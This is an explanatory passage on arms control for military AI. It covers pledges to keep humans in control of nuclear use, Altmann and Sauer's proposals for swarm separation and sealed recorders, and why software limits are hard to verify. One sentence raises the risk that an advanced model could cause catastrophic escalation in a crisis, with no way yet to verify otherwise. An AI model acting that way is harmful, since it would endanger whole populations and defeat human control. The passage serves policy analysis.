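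States have made the most progress in agreeing to limit AI's role in the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this in November 2024. For other weapons, Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart and stop them from targeting nuclear forces. They thought states would refuse to give up so much military capability, and preferred a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

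Any such agreement is hard to verify, because operators can change a weapon's permissions without changing its hardware, even minutes after an inspection. Altmann and Sauer suggest putting a sealed recorder in every weapon for inspectors to examine after a suspected violation. The recorders would show who gave an order, but not what an AI model would do in the next crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is not yet a way to verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

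Limits on where autonomous weapons operate are easier to check than limits on their software. Suppose two rivals agreed to keep their drone swarms at least 50 kilometres apart. Drones flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to cross the gap, which is about as much warning as a country could get of a ballistic missile attack. Each side could use radar to check that the other was keeping its distance, and neither would have to show its code to inspectors.
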